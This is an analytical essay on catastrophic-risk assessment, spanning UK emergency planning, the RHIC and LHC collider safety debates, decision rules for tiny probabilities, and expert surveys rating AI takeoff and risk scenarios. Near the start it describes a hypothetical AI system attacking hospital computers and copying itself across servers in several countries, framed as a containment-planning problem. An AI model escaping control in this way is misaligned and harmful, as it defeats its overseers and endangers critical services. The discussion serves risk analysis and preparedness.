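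These incidents make the chronic label look incomplete. Each one had a beginning and an end, and a serious one would need an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. The chronic category fits job losses and disinformation well, but not an AI system breaking into a hospital's computers.

Officials could answer that the register already covers such an event under cyber attacks, but that might prepare them for only part of the response. The guide says that they keep track of how AI changes the other risks, and a hospital without working computers needs the same help whether a criminal or a runaway program is responsible. Stopping the source of the attack could be very different. Police can arrest a criminal, but to stop an AI system that has copied itself to servers in several countries, the government might need data-centre operators to identify and shut down the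 right machines within hours. As with mass testing in 2020, no other emergency would lead planners to build that capability. RAND, a research organisation, studied loss-of-control emergencies for the government and recommended agreed criteria for detecting them, clear rules for raising the alarm and containment measures prepared in advance.

On 12 October 2026 the UK government announced measures that include preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

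Listing AI as an acute risk would give planners a scenario to rehearse, but under the present method that scenario would leave out the most severe outcomes. In a 2023 paper, the UK Government found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, though it noted that many experts considered one highly unlikely. The rules for a reasonable worst case exclude highly unlikely extremes at the start. Officials would therefore probably write a scenario in which engineers contain an AI system after it does great damage, and the risk matrix would omit the possibility that nobody contains it.

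## The Large Hadron Collider and how small a probability can be ignored

British planners leave "highly unlikely extremes" out of their scenarios. Physicists could not do the same when people asked whether a new collider might destroy the Earth, because that was the only outcome people feared. They had to argue that its probability was small enough to ignore, although there was no agreed threshold.

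### Three fears

The debate began in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory was due to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash together two beams of gold nuclei travelling in opposite directions. That July, *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek about strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), but the press took up the story.

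Wilczek then reviewed the danger with Jaffe, Busza and one other physicist. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, covered three possibilities. A collision might create a tiny black hole that swallows the matter around it and grows. If empty space is not already in its lowest energy state, a collision might push it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or a collision might produce a strangelet, a small lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei.

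A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It would then capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. In the worst case, this would continue until the whole planet had become a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

This could happen only if strange matter were stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the stable kind were negatively charged, and the collider could make it. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They considered the theoretical case conclusive but also looked for evidence that relied less on theory.

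### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles, many of them atomic nuclei, that travel through space. They have been colliding with other matter for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy planets or stars, astronomers should see the results.

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this argument to vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe from which effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of about 2 in 10^36 on the chance of a disaster.

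Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. If a cosmic ray hitting the Moon produced a strangelet, it would keep moving fast and probably break up in the lunar soil. In a collider, two equal beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. The Moon's survival might therefore not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

To close this gap, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and make the stars explode. The explosions would look like supernovae, and a typical galaxy has only a few supernovae per thousand years. From that rate, the physicists calculated that the chance of a disaster was below 1 in 50 million over RHIC's ten-year life.

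Their argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might live long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay before reaching a star. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that the supernova bound would fail in that case. Their own bounds, based on the Moon, varied by a factor of 500,000 depending on the assumptions about how strangelets form.

### Kent's multiplication

The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound was 1 in 500 million per year, so over that period it allows about a 63% chance that the collider would destroy the Earth.

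Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected to both claims. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The table applies his method to the main bounds, using the revised figures for the Moon.

| Bound for RHIC | Probability over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
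| Vacuum decay | 2 in 10^36 | effectively none |
| Strangelets, from the Moon, mildest assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Strangelets, from supernovae | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Strangelets, from supernovae, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Strangelets, from the Moon, harshest assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and would be if current theory was right. But anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as large as the bound allows. Kent doubted that RHIC would have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

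The Moon bounds are also weaker than they look, because they are set at the level of risk where cosmic rays would, on average, have produced one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving at that level, so excluding a risk with 95% confidence would require a bound about three times higher.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases. In the revised review, they say that they did not try to set an acceptable limit or weigh the probability against the severity of the outcome. It was reasonable for physicists to restrict their work in this way, but it left the weighing to somebody else, and Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly based on the first version. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that none of this means RHIC was dangerous.

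Kent also tried to work out an acceptable limit. British policy on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk until the people most exposed, often only a handful, had less than a 1 in a million chance per year of serious harm. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year. If the planet could support 10 billion people for another billion years, its destruction would also prevent about 10^17 future lives, and the limit would fall to 1 in 10^22. He acknowledged that counting future lives was controversial.

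### What survivors can infer

The cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a different flaw in the reassurances. People can only live on a planet that has not been destroyed, so they would see a long history of survival even if planets were destroyed often and their own had been extremely lucky. The Earth's age is therefore poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our own luck. Other planets and very old stars still exist, and in most scenarios we would be here to notice if they had been destroyed. Vacuum decay is an exception because it travels at the speed of light and would kill observers as soon as they could see it. For that case, they used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common,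 most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before their regions of space were destroyed.

They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given planet no more than about once in a billion years. They then used the Brookhaven review's estimate that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. This put the risk from accelerators at no more than 1 in a trillion per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

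Kent disagreed in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, arguing that if catastrophes strike only planets that have already formed, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence either way. Kent's objection seems right for strangelets and black holes. But vacuum decay would also destroy regions where planets had not yet formed, so Tegmark and Bostrom's argument may still work there, where it was most needed.

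His other, more damaging objection is that under pessimistic assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural collisions are only about 10 times as dangerous as accelerators, not 1,000 times. Those assumptions would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion per year. They are unlikely, but nobody had shown that their probability was anywhere near as low as 1 in a trillion.

### Three defences against black holes

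The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, was nearly complete in 2008. CERN asked five physicists to update an earlier safety study. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that cosmic-ray collisions on the Earth had already been equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and those across the visible universe to 10^31.

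Most of the public concern was about microscopic black holes, which the LHC could produce according to some theories with extra dimensions of space. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) analyzes this risk in detail. Its argument has three parts, each needed only if the one before it fails.

Physicists expect a microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once by emitting particles, as Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. No experiment has directly detected this radiation, but several independent lines of theory support the prediction.

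If black holes don't evaporate, most of them should start out with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, yet both have survived. To avoid stopping, the black holes would have to lose their charge through a process much like evaporation, which this scenario assumes doesn't happen.

If the black holes are both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays might pass through the Earth, while slower ones from the LHC could be trapped. How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance at which extra dimensions start to change gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, growth would take longer than the Sun has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, white dwarfs, which are dense enough to trap black holes made by cosmic rays, would have been destroyed by them long before reaching the ages astronomers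 observe. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every distance.

Giddings and Mangano made the least favourable assumption wherever they were uncertain, so they assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10^40 in a talk.

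The LHC has run high-energy collisions since 2010 without causing a catastrophe, but Tegmark and Bostrom showed that survivors should not treat their own survival as strong evidence of safety. Bigger colliders raise the question again. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

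### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability of 1 in 10^40 is far smaller than the chance that a physicist has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), three researchers at Oxford, turned this observation into a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that a safety analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound.

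Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the total probability of X has two parts:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report puts the risk, P(X|A), at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000.

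- If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about 1 in a billion
- If the argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million

The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second line. For a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500. The total would be almost the same if the reported risk were zero. If the reported risk were 10%, the same allowance for error would barely change it.

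Extra uncertainty could lower a middling probability estimate as easily as raise it. But an estimate of 1 in a billion can fall by at most 1 in a billion, while it can rise by far more.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. One statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions were for honest mistakes, and many papers with serious flaws are never retracted.

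To estimate how often people make simple arithmetic slips, they looked at hospitals, where about 1 to 2% of drug doses were wrong even though staff have strong reasons to get them right. Physicists are probably more careful and have more time to check, so the three suggested an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation. The argument by Dar and colleagues had around 30 steps. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to exclude.

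An argument can also rest on an incomplete model or a false theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers understood the relevant physics but had left reactions involving one form of lithium out of their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was false, since nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

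These error rates come mostly from medicine and may not transfer to a physics paper that many hostile readers have checked. The weakest number in the calculation is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean that the thing is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw in the earlier reasoning, the Earth was in no more danger than before, and they still arrived at a low risk. A collider disaster would require both a relevant mistake and a chain of strange facts about nature. The estimate of one in 1,000 could therefore be much too high, but a particular lower number is hard to defend. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody has much idea what the value is.

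They therefore worked backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. If society would accept 1,000 from the LHC, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They wanted someone to argue for such a figure before the safety report was treated as settling the question.

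Independent arguments are the best way to reduce the error term. If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is 1 in 1,000, the error term falls to 1 in a billion. If the arguments share assumptions, so that the second has a 10% chance of failing whenever the first does, the error term is 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times higher but still lower than with a single argument.

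The black-hole analysis is strong because its arguments rest on different grounds. The evaporation argument depends on quantum theory, while the last argument depends on the ages of stars. Rechecking a calculation guards against arithmetic errors but not against a false theory, so a new argument on different grounds is usually worth more than a third check of an old one.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

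The damage from a collider at least has a ceiling if one counts only people now alive. For climate change nobody can say where the ceiling is. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that under certain conditions the expected loss is then infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. It depends on three main assumptions:

- Each further fall in consumption hurts more than the last, and the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
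- Nothing we know sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall.
- People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited amount of data.

The third assumption makes the tail fat. If damage follows a normal distribution, extreme values are extremely rare, and someone who knows the distribution's spread can nearly ignore them. But with only a few observations, one must allow for the spread being larger than the data suggest. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a distribution whose tail shrinks much more slowly, and no finite amount of data makes that tail thin.

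The expected loss becomes infinite when the welfare loss grows faster than its probability shrinks. Let y be the size of the fall in consumption, with each unit dividing consumption by about 2.7. Under a standard assumption about risk aversion, each unit also multiplies the welfare loss by about 2.7, so the loss is about 22,000 times larger at y = 20 than at y = 10. In a normal distribution with a spread of 1, the outcome at 20 is about 10^65 times less likely than the one at 10, so it adds almost nothing to the expected loss. In a fat tail that shrinks with the fourth power of y, the outcome at 20 is only 16 times less likely. Each further step then adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

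In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agrees that the choice of distribution is important but concludes that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The expected loss is finite if the possible loss is limited or the tail is thin enough. The first assumption is also hard to accept as a description of what people want, because it implies that society should give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of losing all consumption.

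Nordhaus is right that the infinity disappears under slightly different assumptions, but the practical problem remains. Weitzman replied that one can always cap the loss, but that the result then depends heavily on the cap, which the data can't determine. Collider estimates have the same problem once they include future generations. Kent's figure of 10^17 lives assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth, and a more expansive guess would raise the expected loss by many orders of magnitude without any change in the physics.

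### Four rules for deciding

Expected loss is the simplest rule to apply to a collider. At a probability of 1 in a million, the expected loss is 6,500 deaths, far too many for an experiment. At 1 in a trillion it is 0.0065 deaths, which is probably less than the expected loss from ordinary accidents in building the machine. But with 10^17 future lives at stake, even 1 in a trillion means an expected loss of 100,000 lives. The rule gives a clear answer once somebody has settled the probability and the value of future people. It also has to include benefits, since a discovery in physics might save lives.

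Another approach is to ignore any probability below a threshold. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men did not worry about. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been above 3 in a million, but Kent could find no calculation behind that figure. Some people involved in collider policy discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is below the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion per year.

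Under Buffon's threshold, the harshest Moon bound in the table would count as zero, even though it implies 60,000 expected deaths. The asteroid test is stricter, but Kent asks why the existence of one risk should justify taking another that people could easily avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes.

Applying a threshold to each experiment separately also doesn't limit the total risk. A thousand experiments, each with a risk just under 1 in a million, could all pass a 1 in a million test and together carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The result also depends on which probability is tested. Mangano's estimate of 1 in 10^40 passes any threshold, but hardly any estimate for a new kind of experiment is below 1 in a billion once it includes the chance that the argument behind it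 is flawed.

The maximin rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If running the LHC could destroy the Earth and leaving it off could not, the rule forbids running it, even if the probability of destruction is 1 in 10^40. But somebody could reply that leaving it off might also end in disaster, if humanity later needed the physics it would have discovered. The two worst outcomes are then equally bad, and the rule cannot decide between the options. The result depends on which outcomes count as possible, and in the futures cone that category includes almost anything. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limits maximin to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. He also requires the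 threats to be realistic.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a compromise in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He wants regulators to start with expected loss, so that they do not overlook a catastrophe just because it is unlikely. They should then consider further harms that a disaster could trigger, and may pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. Where nobody can assign probabilities, he accepts that regulators may sometimes try to eliminate the worst outcome, but they must consider the cost of the precaution and any new dangers it creates.

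For the LHC, Sunstein's approach would probably have meant paying for more safety research before switching it on, because a delay would do little harm compared with the possible catastrophe, and independent arguments can greatly reduce the risk estimate. Kent made a similar suggestion for RHIC, including early experiments to test the new physics before the full programme began. But Sunstein's approach includes no rule for when to stop the research, so someone still has to decide when the remaining probability is low enough.

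### Pascal's mugging

One objection to taking tiny probabilities seriously is that if a large enough disaster outweighs any improbability, anyone can block any activity, or demand any payment, by describing one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In a dialogue that Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet, and Pascal hands it over.

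Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. Colliders differ in that people have at least described how running one could cause a catastrophe. The reply is less effective against the mugger, because his promise makes a reward slightly more likely if Pascal pays than if he refuses.

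Bradley Monton accepts the objection and rejects expected value for such cases. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise they may give up everything for long shots that almost certainly fail. Expected value is a good guide when someone makes many similar bets and the results average out, but each person has only one lifetime in which a long shot could succeed. He allows the threshold to vary between people, within reason.

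Hayden Wilkinson defends the opposite view in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). He uses "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny enough chance of a vast enough benefit to a modest certain one. Suppose you can save one life for certain, or accept a 99% chance of saving ten. Most people would take the second option. Now suppose you are repeatedly offered ten times as many lives in exchange for lowering the probability by 1% of its current value. Each trade looks as good as the last, but after about 2,060 of them, the chance of saving anybody is 1 in a billion. To avoid ending up there, you must either reject one of the trades, even though it is almost identical to the one before, or give up the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has other strange consequences, such as making a choice depend on events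 in distant places that it cannot affect. He finds these consequences harder to accept than fanaticism.

Wilkinson's argument shows that any fixed probability threshold will be arbitrary at the cutoff, but so are many useful rules, such as speed limits. A government that had to act on every sufficiently extravagant claim would also be easy to exploit. Monton's case is weaker for public decisions than for private ones, because a government faces many unlikely catastrophes, and the combined risk from ignoring all of them is larger than the risk from ignoring any one.

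Neither view settles the collider case by itself. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10^40 and only the present population is at stake, the expected loss is negligible and both sides would switch the machine on. If it is 1 in a million, few people would call the concern a Pascal's mugging, since Compton treated a risk of about that size as the limit for a wartime weapon. The disagreement matters most between those probabilities, and mainly for people who count a vast number of future lives.

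*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on how to assess public warnings of catastrophe, argues that the mugging objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

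## Surveys that rate AI scenarios by likelihood and severity

Physicists could check their fears about colliders against how long stars have survived. AI researchers have no comparable record because no AI takeoff has happened. Most probabilities given for AI scenarios therefore come from asking people, whose answers depend on who they are and, to a surprising extent, on how the question is worded.

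### An early map of AI futures

In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey of the US National Intelligence University made an early attempt to rate AI futures for both likelihood and severity. They split the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed, the kind of organisation that builds the first advanced system, and the strength of international governance. Each dimension had three or four conditions, and they asked about these 47 conditions rather than whole scenarios.

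The researchers used one questionnaire to ask how likely each condition was, and a second to ask how far each would increase or decrease stability, safety or security if it occurred. They approached AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums on AI safety. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge. They averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

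| Takeoff | Duration | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or longer | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | Months to years | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Moderate, competitive | Months to years | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fast | Hours to weeks | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Fast takeoff had the highest impact score of all 47 conditions. It ranks third among the four takeoff speeds by likelihood, but first by likelihood times impact (0.40, against 0.33 for the uncontrolled moderate takeoff). That product is only a rough guide, because the impact scale, like the one in the Canadian disruption ratings, doesn't measure deaths or money.

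Respondents rated the likelihood of each takeoff speed separately, and the four scores add up to 1.88, so the 0.45 for fast takeoff is not a 45% chance. If exactly one of the four speeds had to happen, their probabilities would add up to 1, and scaling the scores down to fit would give fast takeoff about 24%.

*Instructions*, the form that respondents filled in, also told them to assume that AI can reach radically transformative abilities this century and improve itself, so someone who doubted this could still have rated a fast takeoff as likely. The form defined its likelihood words in two different ways, with "very unlikely" meaning 5–20% in one place and 0–10% in another. It defined a fast takeoff as one lasting hours or weeks, so a three-month takeoff, which many people would call fast, counts as moderate. A separate guide, *Definitions for Conditions*, describes the slow takeoff and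 both moderate ones but has no entry for the fast one.

### From scores to stories

The 14 dimensions allow 15,116,544 combinations, too many to write up. Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis, a method that compares every condition with every other and removes pairs that make no sense together, which left 1,120 pairs. For each pair, they averaged the two impact scores and the two likelihood scores, then used an algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups with similar values. They wrote a scenario for each group.

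In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and AI advances slowly. In "Accelerating Change", large companies compete while institutions struggle to keep up. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", general abilities emerge from many connected systems, none of them very capable alone. The fourth scenario, "Emergence", includes fast takeoff. In it, an arms race leads to a sudden jump in capability inside a closed company or government programme before 2042. The researchers rated this scenario somewhat unlikely, with very high impact.

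Averaging is the wrong way to combine the likelihoods of outcomes that must occur together. In one of the paper's examples, human-level general AI (0.51) and a competitive takeoff (0.55) get a combined likelihood of 0.53. But a pair can't be more likely than its less likely member, so the probability is at most 0.51. The error is larger for a fast takeoff in the United States or Europe, which averages 0.62 even though a fast takeoff anywhere scored only 0.45. If speed and region were unrelated, multiplying their scores would give 0.35.

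The error also grows as a scenario includes more conditions. If a scenario fixes all 14 dimensions, and each condition has an even chance and is independent of the others, the average likelihood of the conditions is still 50%, but the chance of the whole combination is about 1 in 16,000.

Grouping by similar scores can also produce odd storylines. "Emergence" is set in a non-Western country, although respondents rated the United States or Europe much more likely to develop advanced AI first (0.78, against 0.54 for Asia-Pacific).

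Kilian and colleagues could reply that they were not forecasting, since they told respondents on the form that the project was for "exploratory scenario development only". The method works well enough for collecting material for stories. It also keeps the severe case in view, because "Emergence" is described as fully as the likelier scenarios. But it can mislead a reader who takes "somewhat unlikely" as the probability of that particular story. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI policy, says the four scenarios can predict the future only as well as the expert judgements behind them.

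### Spreading 100 points over five levels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a better way to ask about severity. The researchers recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and experts rated only those they knew about.

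For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. "Substantial" meant up to 99 casualties or a loss of up to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to a million deaths or a loss of up to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

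Each expert did this for two futures. Under business as usual, governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
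|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%.

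These figures show that a tier, or any single score, can hide how likely an expert thinks catastrophe is. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on "severe", the fourth of five levels, while another puts 50 on each of the levels on either side, "substantial" and "catastrophic". Both average 4, so the risks they rated would go in the same tier, but only the second expert gives catastrophe a 50% chance.

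The real results contain milder versions of this. Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers release unsafe systems, had the same average severity as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe was about 5 percentage points lower. AI systems that pursue their own goals were not in the top five for average severity, but their chance of catastrophe was about 17%, higher than that of false information. A government that addressed risks in order of average severity would reach false information first.

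A distribution can also show how a precaution changes the tail. Mitigations lowered average severity by about half a point or less for every risk, but they more than halved the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask whether any particular measure would work, and they described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code.

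### How bad is "catastrophic"?

The top severity level, like the top impact band on the UK risk matrix, has no upper limit. It runs from a million deaths to human extinction, an 8,000-fold difference, so a rating at that level doesn't show how many deaths the expert had in mind.

The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the human one. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths. If the two thresholds are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000, a small fraction of what regulators in rich countries normally assume. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture. So an expert who expected an expensive wave of cyberattacks and one who expected an engineered plague could both have put 20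 points on "catastrophic".

Probability estimates are much lower when the threshold for a catastrophe is stricter. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe meant, for example, 800 million deaths. The tournament estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The probabilities for the 18 risks also don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap heavily. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the same arms race could worsen several risks at once. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn readers against inferring one.

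The averages may also hide sharp disagreement. If nine experts give catastrophe a 1% chance and a tenth gives it 91%, the average is 10%, an estimate none of them holds. In the study, experts disagreed most about this top level. A planner who trusts all ten equally can still use the average to calculate expected loss, but should know that one expert's estimate accounts for most of the result.

That makes the choice of experts important. Some nominated themselves, and people who study a danger for a living may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than do superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests who are usually not specialists in the subject.

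The study had no question about takeoff speed. The closest risks it covered were dangerous capabilities (defined to include AI that can develop AI) and systems that pursue their own goals. Some experts thought such systems unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found them implausible with current designs.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve people's forecasts, surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In November 2025 it reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance and "slow" progress a 28% chance, leaving 49% for "moderate" progress.

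In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. In the slow one, it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it that way.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum soon raised two objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). One was that the slow scenario assumed too much progress. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and the choices offered might lead people to treat a good deal of progress as the minimum.

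One of the institute's researchers replied, in a personal capacity, that panellists had to choose the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The researcher said the question was not meant to capture the extremes and that other questions in the survey covered a wider range. Some people, the researcher added, had even objected that the slow scenario had already happened.

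Progress in AI software since then has made the slow scenario look less ambitious. But the objection to the design still seems right, because a panellist who expects stagnation gives the same answer as one who expects the slow scenario in full. The top of the scale has the same problem, since a world slightly ahead of the rapid scenario and a world after a fast takeoff would both count as "rapid", although the harm could be very different.

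The other objection proved more serious. Respondents estimated what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The critic compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose three panellists all answer 23% for rapid progress, each giving the share they expect on average:

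- Ana is sure that opinion will be divided, with 23% choosing "rapid" and most of the others "moderate". She sees no chance that "rapid" will get the most votes.
- Ben thinks the outcome will be obvious to everyone. He sees a 23% chance that the whole panel chooses "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody does.
- Carla sees a 50% chance that "rapid" gets 40% of the votes and the other two get 30% each. Otherwise, she expects it to get 6%.

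So the same answer is compatible with a 0%, 23% or 50% chance that "rapid" wins the vote. A panellist might also give the most likely share instead of the average, and Ben would then have answered 0%.

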